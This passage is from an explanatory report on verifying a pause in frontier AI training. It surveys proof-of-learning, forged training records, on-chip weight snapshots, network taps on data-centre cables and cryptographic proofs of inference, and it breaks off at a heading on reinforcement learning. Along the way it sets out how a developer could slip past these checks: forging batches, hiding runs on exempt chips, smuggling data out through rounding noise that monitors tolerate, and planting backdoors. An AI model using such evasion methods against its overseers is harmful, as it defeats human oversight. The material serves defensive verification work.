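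That rule would be worthwhile because it gives a date before which the recorded run cannot have started. The hidden run could still benefit the developer, who could use the hidden model to write training data for a properly recorded successor, or remember which settings had worked. If the developer never submits the hidden weights, the verifier has no record of that run and so no seed to check.

### Leaving data out of a valid record

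Researchers have studied in more detail the related question of whether a record can show that a declared run did *not* use certain data. This matters when a pause permits some training, because a developer might declare a harmless fine-tuning run but leave out the rollouts it also used from a forbidden RL environment.

The work began with Europe's privacy laws, which let people ask a company to delete their data and may then require a company that has trained a model on the data to make the model "unlearn" it. The most direct method is to train again without the data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked whether a company could use a proof-of-learning record to prove that it had retrained without the data. They concluded that it could not, because the company could fake the proof by editing its old record.

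The cheat here is the model's owner, and this makes forgery much easier. A thief who has only the final weights must invent a whole path of checkpoints. The owner already has a genuine path and can leave every checkpoint as it is. It has to change only the batches that contained the unwanted item, replacing each with another batch that moves the weights by almost the same amount. If $w_i$ and $w_{i+1}$ are consecutive checkpoints and $g$ is the training step, the owner needs a replacement batch $\tilde{b}_i$ without the item such that

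$$\|w_{i+1} - g(w_i, \tilde{b}_i)\| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the verifier's tolerance. Thudi and colleagues say that one dataset "forges" another when its batches can replace the other's in this way at every step.

Such replacements exist because a training step averages over many examples. If $\mu$ is the average result of a step from a given checkpoint, $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one example to the next (summed over all the weights) and $m$ is the number of examples in the batch, then

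$$\Pr\big[\|g(w, b) - \mu\| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{m\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As batches grow, the right side approaches zero. Two large batches drawn from the same source then both fall close to $\mu$, and so within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues prove that someone who can choose the batch size and keep drawing fresh data can eventually find a forgery for any tolerance above zero.

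To carry out the attack, the owner draws many random batches that leave out the item, calculates the step each would produce and keeps the one that lands closest to the recorded checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, trained on the 60,000 images of the MNIST dataset. With 1,000 images per batch, the forged steps differed from the recorded checkpoints by about $10^{-6}$. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the dataset's images, the error stayed below $10^{-4}$. If the verifier accepted errors of that size, an owner could therefore claim to have deleted most of the dataset.

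In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) applied the idea to membership inference attacks, which are statistical tests that guess whether a model trained on a given item, for example from how confidently the model handles it. They asked whether a model's owner could rebut a correct guess by producing a training record that omits the item. Their experiments used LeNet5 on MNIST and two larger networks, with 1.5 million and 5.75 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They reused forged batches for many items at once, which reduced the computation about a thousandfold compared with forging a record for each item separately.

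They report valid rebuttals for at least 98.8% of the MNIST images and 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. To count as valid, a forged record had to lead to nearly the same weights, and membership tests had to give the same answers for the forged model as for the original. Such a rebuttal is enough to raise doubt about a membership test, but a verifier with a very tight tolerance could still reject the record.

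The method also fails for unusual items. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a very simple model, trained on one example at a time. If all the other examples lie in a subspace and the item lies outside it, no other example can produce the same gradient. More generally, an outlier may push the weights in a direction that the rest of the data cannot reproduce. This should help a verifier looking for training that is very different from the declared work.

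### Disputes over how practical the forgery is

Baluta and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue the opposite. They give conditions that a verifier can check efficiently on a real checkpoint and that guarantee no other set of training samples produces exactly the same step. Every checkpoint they sampled met the conditions, including ones the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Thudi and colleagues' definition of forgery allows a small error, while Baluta and colleagues require exact equality and point out that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

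An exact standard assumes that the verifier can repeat the steps exactly. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) called this standard unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable, and measured how much error a verifier has to accept. They trained four networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and repeated individual steps from the records ten times. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest error from honest repetition was about $10^{-6}$. For LeNet on MNIST, it was about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of chip. The earlier attack's error of $10^{-6}$ on nearly the same task is about a hundred times larger than that LeNet error.

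They then ran the forging attacks on their own records. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones in 32-bit arithmetic and in one of the two common 16-bit formats, and about 100 times larger in the other, bfloat16. Replacing one example in a batch was easier, but the results varied widely during training. Forgery worked best when the model already handled the example well, because the example then hardly affected the gradient. The model rarely handles it well early in training, but the forger has to replace it there too, because the example appears once in every pass through the data.

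For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that no forger can find a replacement with zero error when each batch contains one example. With larger batches there can be infinitely many exact replacements, but the ones they could construct were not valid images, because the pixel values fell outside the permitted set. They know of no efficient method for finding valid ones and suspect that no such method exists.

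Their results give a careful verifier an advantage over the known attacks, but the tolerance is hard to set. A verifier who repeats LeNet steps on an RTX 4090 sees errors of about $10^{-8}$ and might choose that as the tolerance. An honest developer who trained on an older V100 could fail this test, since Suliman and colleagues measured errors of up to $10^{-6}$ between the two chips. Under a pause, the verifier can probably obtain the same type of chip as the developer, so a tight tolerance is more feasible than in a copyright suit against a company whose hardware is unknown.

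Forgery is probably easier with large models than it was in these experiments. Developers commonly train large models with much larger batches and in bfloat16, where honest errors can be up to 1,000 times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one example in a batch of 100 in bfloat16, the forgery error was sometimes as small as the honest error. So a developer might be able to remove a few examples from the record of a large run. Hiding an entire forbidden dataset looks much harder, because the forger would have to replace whole batches repeatedly. No tests on models of that size support either conclusion.

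If the critics are right, a verifier who can repeat training steps precisely enough could tie every step of a declared run to the data that produced it. That would be very useful for checking whether the small runs permitted during a pause were what the developer declared. The argument about the hidden copy would still hold, because that copy's steps appear in no record.

### Finding something that a hidden run must change

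For the verifier to do better, it needs an observation $O$ that does not come from the developer's choice of what to submit, and that behaves differently when the hidden run takes place:

$$\Pr[O \mid X'] \ne \Pr[O \mid X]$$

To detect a hidden run, the verifier needs a difference that stands out from ordinary variation and that the developer can't easily remove. A hidden run occupies chips, fills their memory and draws power, and somebody has to start it. The verifier therefore has to look for evidence in the physical and human resources that training uses.

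*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names two main ways to show that chips are not taking part in a large training run. The first is to make the chips unable to do so, for instance by limiting the connections between small groups of them so that the groups cannot exchange gradients fast enough. The second is to show that a large enough share of the chips' computing time went to other work.

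*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use dedicated hardware to show that it carried out no forbidden run. The developer would provide verified receipts for all its workloads, showing that none contributed to such a run and that their operations add up to the full capacity of its data centres. A processor that monitors the chips could also confirm that some of them were idle or offline.

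In the example, the hidden run used 1% of the fleet's chip-hours, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of them to rule out such a run. The verifier would also need independent evidence that the list of 100,000 chips is complete.

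## Requiring a declared history for weights found on the chips

The hidden copy of the frozen model went unnoticed because the developer chose which records to submit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that limits that choice. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Each AI chip would occasionally log what is in its memory. An inspector would later pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer for a training record that explains the weights in them. Refusing to provide one would count as a sign of guilt, as it would in a financial audit.

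Requiring a declared history gives proof-of-learning a use during a pause. If a developer has trained in secret, honest records of its permitted work are no longer enough. Once the copy's weights appear in a log, the developer has to admit the run, refuse to answer or forge a record.

### From a snapshot to an inspection

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split the weights into shards and put one on each chip. With a trillion weights spread over 1,000 chips, each shard might contain a billion. Training updates each shard at every step, so at any moment each chip's memory contains recent weights from the run.

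In Shavit's design, the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) briefly freezes the chip at random moments, for example once every ten days on average. During each freeze, it copies the shard to the developer's storage and computes a hash of it. It then either writes the hash to a part of the chip that only the firmware can change, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

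The developer regularly reports the hashes from all its chips, along with hashes of the matching training records. If each chip saves one snapshot every ten days, 100,000 chips produce 900,000 snapshots in 90 days, and about 9,000 of them would come from the 1,000 chips running the hidden copy. The developer could leave those out of its report, so the inspector also examines a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads its log and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit concedes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

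For each sampled hash, the developer must supply the original shard and a record of the training that led to it. The two sides check these on a small cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats selected stretches of training and compares the result with the shard, allowing for hardware noise. It reports only whether the record passed, so the verifier never sees the weights or the data.

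One shard is enough to identify a training run. Even if the verifier rounded every weight to a single bit, a shard of a million weights could take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different values, so an unrelated run would practically never produce the same shard.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a hidden run occupies a share $f$ of the chips, and the inspector reads one snapshot from each of $k$ randomly chosen chips. Each snapshot misses the run with probability $1-f$, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

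$$P = 1 - (1-f)^k$$

If the run occupies 5% of the chips, 60 snapshots find it with a probability of about 95%. Smaller runs need many more. For the fleet of 100,000 chips:

| Share of chips | Chips | Chip-hours in 90 days | Snapshots for 95% | Snapshots for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5,000 | 10.8 million | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.16 million | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 216,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

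Dividing three by the share gives a good estimate of the figure in the 95% column. Even the run in the last row, with a hundred H100s working for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, performs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that have not logged anything yet and for repeated inspections. If the firmware takes $\lambda$ snapshots per chip per day on average, the inspector returns every $T_m$ days and the run lasts $T$ days, then catching it with probability $p$ takes

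$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\!\left(1 - f\,(1-e^{-\lambda T_m})\right)} \cdot \frac{T_m}{T}$$

chips per visit. The term $1-e^{-\lambda T_m}$ is the chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot between two visits. With a snapshot every ten days and a visit every 30, it is 95%. The inspector then needs to examine 105 chips a month to have a 95% chance of catching the 1,000-chip run during the pause.

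Shavit proves that training on many chips for a short time makes detection more likely, even though few of those chips would log a snapshot. If a developer used the whole fleet for a little under 22 hours, which is also 1% of the chip-hours, only about 9% of the chips would have logged the run. But every chip the inspector picked would have taken part, so inspecting 34 chips would be enough for a 95% chance of detection. Using fewer chips for longer lowered the chance of detection by less than 5% in the cases Shavit calculated, because the inspector returns repeatedly.

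Shavit estimated how many chips an inspector would have to examine each year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run within 30 days of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100s running at full speed, catching a GPT-3-sized run requires 24,300 inspections a year, almost a quarter of the fleet. A run of about $10^{25}$ operations requires 771, and one of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ requires only 60. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so this fleet would need between a few weeks of one person's work and about 24 full-time inspectors.

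Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching any run of $10^{25}$ operations would then take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had in 2021. Inspecting all owners together would also catch companies that each lend a few chips to a shared run.

These estimates are for a rule that allows training up to a limit. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit promises detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. Under a pause that forbids all training, the first update breaks the rule, so every later snapshot is evidence of a violation.

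### Random chips, honest snapshots and a run that stays put

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses chips independently. H100s usually come eight to a server, and the chips in one server usually work on the same job, so after reading one chip, reading the other seven adds almost nothing. Reading all 64 chips in eight servers finds a training run that uses 5% of the chips about a third of the time, whereas reading 64 chips chosen independently finds it 96% of the time.

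The snapshots must also be accurate, which depends on the firmware. Shavit wants chips to run only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, and chipmakers to sign only firmware that keeps the log. Chips must also block downgrades to older versions that lack logging, and must report early that they have updated, since a developer could otherwise put off the update until just before an inspection. Nvidia used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming chips. These measures don't help if the chipmaker and the developer conspire to put a back door in the firmware, which is a serious worry when a government is under inspection.

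Even firmware that nobody has tampered with has to find the weights. Different training programs store them in different parts of memory, and the chip does not label them. The firmware could log the memory regions where the developer claims to store them, along with a copy of the running code, and the verifier could later check whether the code kept the weights there. In Shavit's stricter alternative, a server that the verifier trusts must approve the code before it runs.

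Developers often fine-tune a model with little compute by freezing its weights and training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. A snapshot of the main weights would then match the frozen model exactly, and the inspector would not notice the training unless the firmware also captured the adapter.

Finally, the run has to stay on chips that keep a log and that the inspector can sample. The log remains on the chip after the run has moved elsewhere. Without it, an inspector could examine only the current contents of memory and would have to arrive unannounced. But a developer could report the chips it used for the run as broken and scrap them, so Shavit recommends an investigation whenever a large number of chips disappear.

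Exemptions are a bigger gap. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell such jobs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. If the developer in the example could exempt 2% of its fleet, it could run the hidden copy on half of the exempt chips, and no number of snapshots from the logged chips would find it. Chips missing from the inspector's list have the same effect, so the design also tracks chips from the factory onwards.

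Reinforcement learning reduces the share of chips whose snapshots can reveal training. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hidden chips generate rollouts with the frozen model and the other 100 train on them. Snapshots from the 900 look like ordinary inference, so $f$ falls from 1% to 0.1% and the inspector needs about 3,000 snapshots instead of 300.

### Explaining the weights in a snapshot

A developer with an incriminating snapshot can forge a training record more easily than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind, because it has a genuine record to alter. It may also be willing to put more resources into the forgery than the run took. Shavit calls the harder task proof-of-training-transcript, in which the verifier should accept only the record of the run that produced the snapshot, or a record very close to it. Shavit defined this problem but left a secure and efficient solution to others.

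A developer's simplest lie would be that the shard contains random starting weights and that no training has happened yet. The developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each "starting" from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent both lies by requiring every run to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public random-number generator, because nobody could find a seed that produces a trained model.

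Shavit also suggests that the firmware log a hash of the data and settings when a run begins. At that point the developer does not know when the firmware will take a snapshot or what the weights will be by then, so it cannot prepare a false record that leads to those weights. This method is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some detection methods, so that a forger has to commit to a record without knowing which tests it must pass.

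A pause makes most of this checking easier. On day 0, the developer can give the verifier hashes of every set of weights it intends to load during the next 90 days, with a separate entry for each way it splits or compresses a model. Inference does not change weights, so snapshots from the chips that serve customers should match the list exactly, and the verifier does not need to rerun any training or allow a margin of error. A hidden copy being trained during the pause would stop matching the list after its first update. If the inspector finds a shard that is not on the list, the developer cannot simply claim that it trained the model before the pause.

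The list would also reduce the storage needed. If every snapshot filled the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, the 900,000 snapshots would take up 72 petabytes, about five times as much as the trillion-weight training record. But most would be copies of the same few shards, and the developer needs to keep each shard only once.

An inspector cannot tell from a shard how large its training run was, so the developer has to keep full records of every run the inspector might sample, including the small runs that the pause permits.

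### Finding data that a record leaves out

A record can account for a snapshot of the weights and still omit some of the data used to train them. Choi and colleagues tried to detect such omissions with a protocol they call proof-of-training-data. Unlike proof-of-learning, it is meant to show exactly which data produced the weights, and to stop any forgery that a cheat has the computing power to produce, even one that takes more computation than the training.

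Their main test relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on data it has just seen. For an item $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they define

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the held-out data is similar material that the developer sets aside and never trains on. If $M$ is high, the model handles the item better than comparable material it has not seen. In their experiments, the average of $M$ over the data between two checkpoints peaked at the second checkpoint and then slowly faded. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint really came from the data in the record by computing the loss on a sample of that data, which is much cheaper than repeating the training.

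The verifier can also use this measure to help estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. By definition, half of the held-out items improve by less than the median held-out item between two checkpoints. If the model trained on all the declared data, far fewer of the declared items should fall below that median, perhaps 10%. If the developer secretly skipped half of the data, the skipped items behave like held-out ones, and the figure rises to 30%. The verifier divides that 30% by the 50% for held-out data and gets 60%, an upper limit on the share skipped.

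Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also analysed published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights, whose makers had released the exact order of the training data. The memory effect was clearer in the larger models, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

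The GPT-2 experiments tested leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data between two checkpoints. Sampling 1% of the data was enough to consistently distinguish even the 5% omission from honest training. A high estimate of how much data was left out does not prove that the developer skipped any, so the verifier would use it to choose which stretches of training to repeat.

Extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test a model's memory of data the verifier has never seen. The memory test did not detect the change when Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more web text to one stretch of training, or when they added 5% more data as computer code. In both cases, however, the weights moved unusually far between the two checkpoints, which would prompt a verifier to repeat that stretch. A cheater could reduce the movement by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but the test for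 omissions can detect that.

The tests also detected a record made by joining two different runs, because the model no longer remembered the earlier data after the join. When Choi and colleagues instead hid a jump behind a series of invented checkpoints, those checkpoints showed no sign of having learned the data in the record. Running the new tests on 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any training the verifier repeats.

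Choi and colleagues list several cheats that remain open:

- adding a modest amount of data to a few stretches of training, which could be enough to plant a back door (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers)
- making very small direct changes to the weights
- temporarily using a smaller step size than the record states, to disguise an unusually large movement
- combining several cheats so that each hides the traces of another

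*PoTS* (2025), a later protocol, focuses on back doors. It describes how an auditor can check a language model's declared training recipe step by step and catch cheating at the step where it happens. Checking a step is three times faster than training it, so auditing every step would still take about a third as long as the training.

The biggest gap for a pause is reinforcement learning, the kind of training at the centre of both August pauses. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to it. The protocol requires the developer to fix the data and its order in advance, which is impossible when the model generates the data during training. The protocol also tests only declared runs, so the verifier needs something like Shavit's snapshots to discover undeclared ones.

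### What has been built since 2023

No AI chip on the market is known to log weights in the way Shavit proposed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and counted cryptographic proof-of-training among the least mature. On-chip metering, which would securely count a chip's operations, has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would then take another four years for enough chips to have it. A log of weights would probably take at least as long, because it needs equally secure firmware that can also find the weights.

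Some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia and other chipmakers offer Confidential Computing, a set of security features that lets several parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing the data to each other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developers have also released open-source software that issues a limited kind of certificate confirming which code and data produced a model. But a developer could delete a certificate or never create one. The review suggests that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, so that an inspector would notice if any were missing.

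It expresses doubt that the security features in current chips, or in the next generation, could withstand a determined government. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update but usually not hardware flaws, so a serious hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Ansari argues for the more modest standard that tampering should leave visible traces, even if nobody can make it impossible. Shavit's inspections also rely on this standard.

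A separate processor might avoid some of these problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. It estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This seems the quickest way to implement Shavit's scheme, although the same review predicts that most verification methods will need years of research.

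The checks on the records are not ready either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that Choi and colleagues' methods need further research before anyone can use them. The largest model Choi and colleagues tested had one billion weights, a thousandth as many as the frozen model in the example. For now, an inspector who visits a paused developer will have no trustworthy history of the weights on the chips and will have to work with what is in memory that day.

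## Checking that servers only run the models they declare

Even without trustworthy logs on the chips, a verifier can monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A developer that keeps serving customers during a pause sends out a huge amount of text, and the verifier can test whether the declared models produced it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements that a promise to run only inference is not enough, because most chips that run AI models can also train them.

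The basic procedure, which *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes in plain terms, goes roughly like this:

1. The developer lists the models it will serve, with a hash of each set of weights, and the code and settings it will run them with.
2. Network taps record everything that enters and leaves the servers.
3. The verifier picks recorded inputs at random, along with the outputs they led to.
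4. A cluster that both sides trust runs the declared model on those inputs.
5. Where the outputs match, the verifier counts the traffic as explained. Where they don't, it treats the output as data of unknown origin.

If all of this worked perfectly, everything that left the servers would follow from the recorded inputs and the declared weights. A hidden training run could still use the chips, but its results could not get out through the cables. The developer might collect them when the pause ends, so a verifier would also want to erase the machines' memory before then.

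### Taps on the outgoing cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for data centres with around 100,000 chips or more, the size of the example fleet. The tap is a box that every cable to the outside world must pass through. It hashes the contents of each packet and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the developer has to send the matching data to a closed facility, which reruns the work without showing the verifier any of the text.

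Neither side would trust electronics that the other had built, because they might leak the developer's secrets or let hidden data past the verifier. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two paths and contain no processor. The developer can check a copy of the signal sent to the verifier to confirm that it contains only the expected hashes.

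Hashing the contents does not block every covert channel (a way for data to leave a monitored machine inside traffic that looks permitted). A message can also be hidden in the numbers that network software picks at random for each packet, or in the gaps between packets. The box replaces the random numbers with new ones that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result. The box also sends the packets on with its own timing.

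Storing the traffic looks affordable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that Google had roughly three million H100 equivalents in late 2025, which processed 480 trillion tokens a month. At that rate, the example fleet would process 48 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 190 terabytes of text at four bytes a token. Streamed replies add around 200 bytes of packaging to each output token. Even if every token were an output, the record would be just under 10 petabytes, less than the 14 petabytes for the trillion-weight training record.

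Nobody has built the box yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. They leave others to work out how to find undeclared chips, make sure that no second cable or radio link bypasses the box, and rerun the recorded work accurately enough to judge it.

### When does a recomputed reply match?

Sampling replies is the easy part of this check. As with memory snapshots, about 300 random replies give a 95% chance of catching an undeclared model that writes 1% of all replies. A verifier who recomputed one reply in 1,000 would need at most 100 chips to keep up with the whole fleet. Fewer would probably be enough, because a server writes a reply one token at a time, while the verifier already has the finished reply and can process all its tokens in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five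 times.

Deciding what counts as a match is difficult because rounding differences arise in inference for the same reason as in training, and servers add to them by processing requests in batches. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service at that moment, and a different size can lead the software to add up the same numbers in a different order. Usually this changes only the last digits of the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Occasionally two tokens are nearly tied and the other one wins, and then all the text after it may change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran the same prompt 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B, a language model with 235 billion weights, and got 80 different replies, even though the model always took its top-scoring token, with no deliberate randomness.

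Normally there is deliberate randomness as well, since services add it to make replies more varied. DiFR deals with this by having the developer and the verifier use the same random seed. At each position, common serving software computes

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

for every possible token $i$, and outputs the token with the highest $z_i$. Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token, $T$ is the "temperature", which sets how random the replies are, and $g_i$ is a random number that the software generates from the seed. The verifier gives the declared model the recorded prompt and reply, recreates the same random numbers and calculates how far the recorded token $t^*$ falls short of its own first choice:

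$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*}$$

If the two agree, $\delta$ is zero. It is small when rounding reversed a near-tie, and large when the declared model would hardly have chosen the token. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold it set using honest runs on trusted hardware.

In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives. The method could detect when a provider had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each. With 300 tokens of output, a compressed model scored higher than an honest one in more than 99.9% of comparisons. Differences between chips made the smallest changes harder to detect. When the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, the method had trouble distinguishing a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one of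 the two main models, but this problem largely went away when the chips matched.

Their main comparison covers two kinds of compression, a wrong seed and a wrong temperature. Someone verifying a pause would instead be looking for weights that have had extra training. A heavily trained copy should be easy to distinguish from the declared model, but a lightly fine-tuned copy might differ from it less than a compressed copy does. The verifier would have to measure this before relying on the threshold.

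Karvonen and colleagues also tested short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which reveal 4-bit compression after only two tokens. These are less useful against covert channels because they show only that the declared model produces these internal values when given this text, not that it chose the text. A developer could write any text, run the declared model over it and submit a valid fingerprint.

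### Rounding noise leaves room for hidden data

If a verifier accepts some mismatches as noise, a dishonest developer could exploit that tolerance. Software on the server could encode a message by deliberately choosing among the tolerated alternatives, and the resulting mismatches would look like rounding errors.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes leave about 1% of the output open to this. Suppose the example fleet writes ten trillion tokens during the pause, or 40 terabytes of text. One per cent of that is 400 gigabytes, or 100 billion tokens. At 0.01%, which the paper's author considers low enough, 4 gigabytes could still get out. Better statistics can lower the limit, but not to zero as long as the verifier has to tolerate any noise.

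Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the verifier does not need the tolerance, because most of the noise is not random. In tests with two widely used programs for running language models, repeated runs matched bit for bit once Cankaya fixed the chip type, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size. The results were also identical on different cards of the same type, and when the text of the other requests in a batch changed, as long as their number stayed the same.

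The one real source of randomness was that some routines let parallel threads add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. Cankaya encountered this only in certain routines for models with integer-compressed weights, and switching to another routine for the same model removed the randomness.

Most of these conditions stay the same from one request to the next, so the developer can declare them once. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one number for each pass through the model. The verifier can then require identical bits, and any difference means something in the declaration is wrong. Alternatively, the developer can use software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites an early version that lost about 20% of throughput, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version.

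The verifier may not need the developer's type of chip. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates how Nvidia's L40, L40S, A100 and H100 chips round, and it predicted every bit of their intermediate results. Most of the tests used separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion weights, although Cankaya also checked one pass through the whole model. For a pause, it is probably more practical to buy some H100s and use the emulator to settle disputes.

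Requiring identical bits takes away part of the saving on recomputation. Processing a finished reply all at once rounds differently from generating it token by token, so the verifier may have to repeat the slower token-by-token process. The verifier also needs exactly the same software as the server, because major library updates changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. Cankaya tested public programs, but a large developer's private serving system may contain routines that nobody outside the company has examined.

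Checking the batch size can also reveal undeclared requests that a developer processes in the same batch as its customers' requests. If the developer reports only the declared number, the verifier's replay will usually round differently, and the results won't match. The rounding therefore provides evidence of what else the chip was doing, which few of these checks do. However, it couldn't reveal extra requests while the model was processing prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the results were then the same for every batch size. While the model was generating replies, longer texts made the results more sensitive to the batch size.

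### Proving a single reply

Recomputation requires somebody to hold the weights and the customer's text. A cryptographic proof avoids this. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare built a prototype called FlashProve, which proves, without revealing the weights, that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Rinberg, Allain, Chiesa and colleagues describe the system in a 2026 technical report that has not been peer reviewed.

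The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary 24-thread processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Before the first proof, the developer must compute a commitment to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Producing a proof took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. If the verifier of the example fleet wanted proofs for one reply in 1,000, the developer would need about 7,200 H100s to produce them, compared with at most 100 for recomputation.

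Rival systems followed within weeks, and their papers describe FlashProve's limits. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if a developer cuts a reply short, the proof treats it as complete. It also proves the work of an integer version of the model, which avoids floating-point noise. The integer version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A developer would therefore have to serve customers the integer version or accept that the proofs concern a slightly different model.

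Solberg's system covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where it stops, but it does not hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the normal floating-point model and proves a random sample of the calculations.

| System | Model in the test | Prover's time compared with inference | Proof size | Time to check |
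| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 72 to 94 times, per GPU | 18.78 MB | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times | 135 MiB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | about 103 times | 8 MiB | 11 seconds |

(The ratios are not directly comparable, because each system measures itself against a different way of running the model.)

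Sampling makes Song's system less strict. With its default settings, a developer could get just under half of the calculations or tokens wrong in every reply and still pass. Song chose those settings to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which would get nearly everything wrong. They are far too loose for a verifier worried about hidden data. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the resources needed for the proof by a factor of 6.6.

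None of these proofs shows what else the same machine was doing. A developer could prove every reply it sent to customers and use the rest of its chips for training, just as it could hand over a valid training record for one run while hiding another. Song also states that the proof shows that the provider possesses a valid calculation, not which GPU did what, so the developer could have produced the reply on a different machine from the one the verifier wants to check.

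### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

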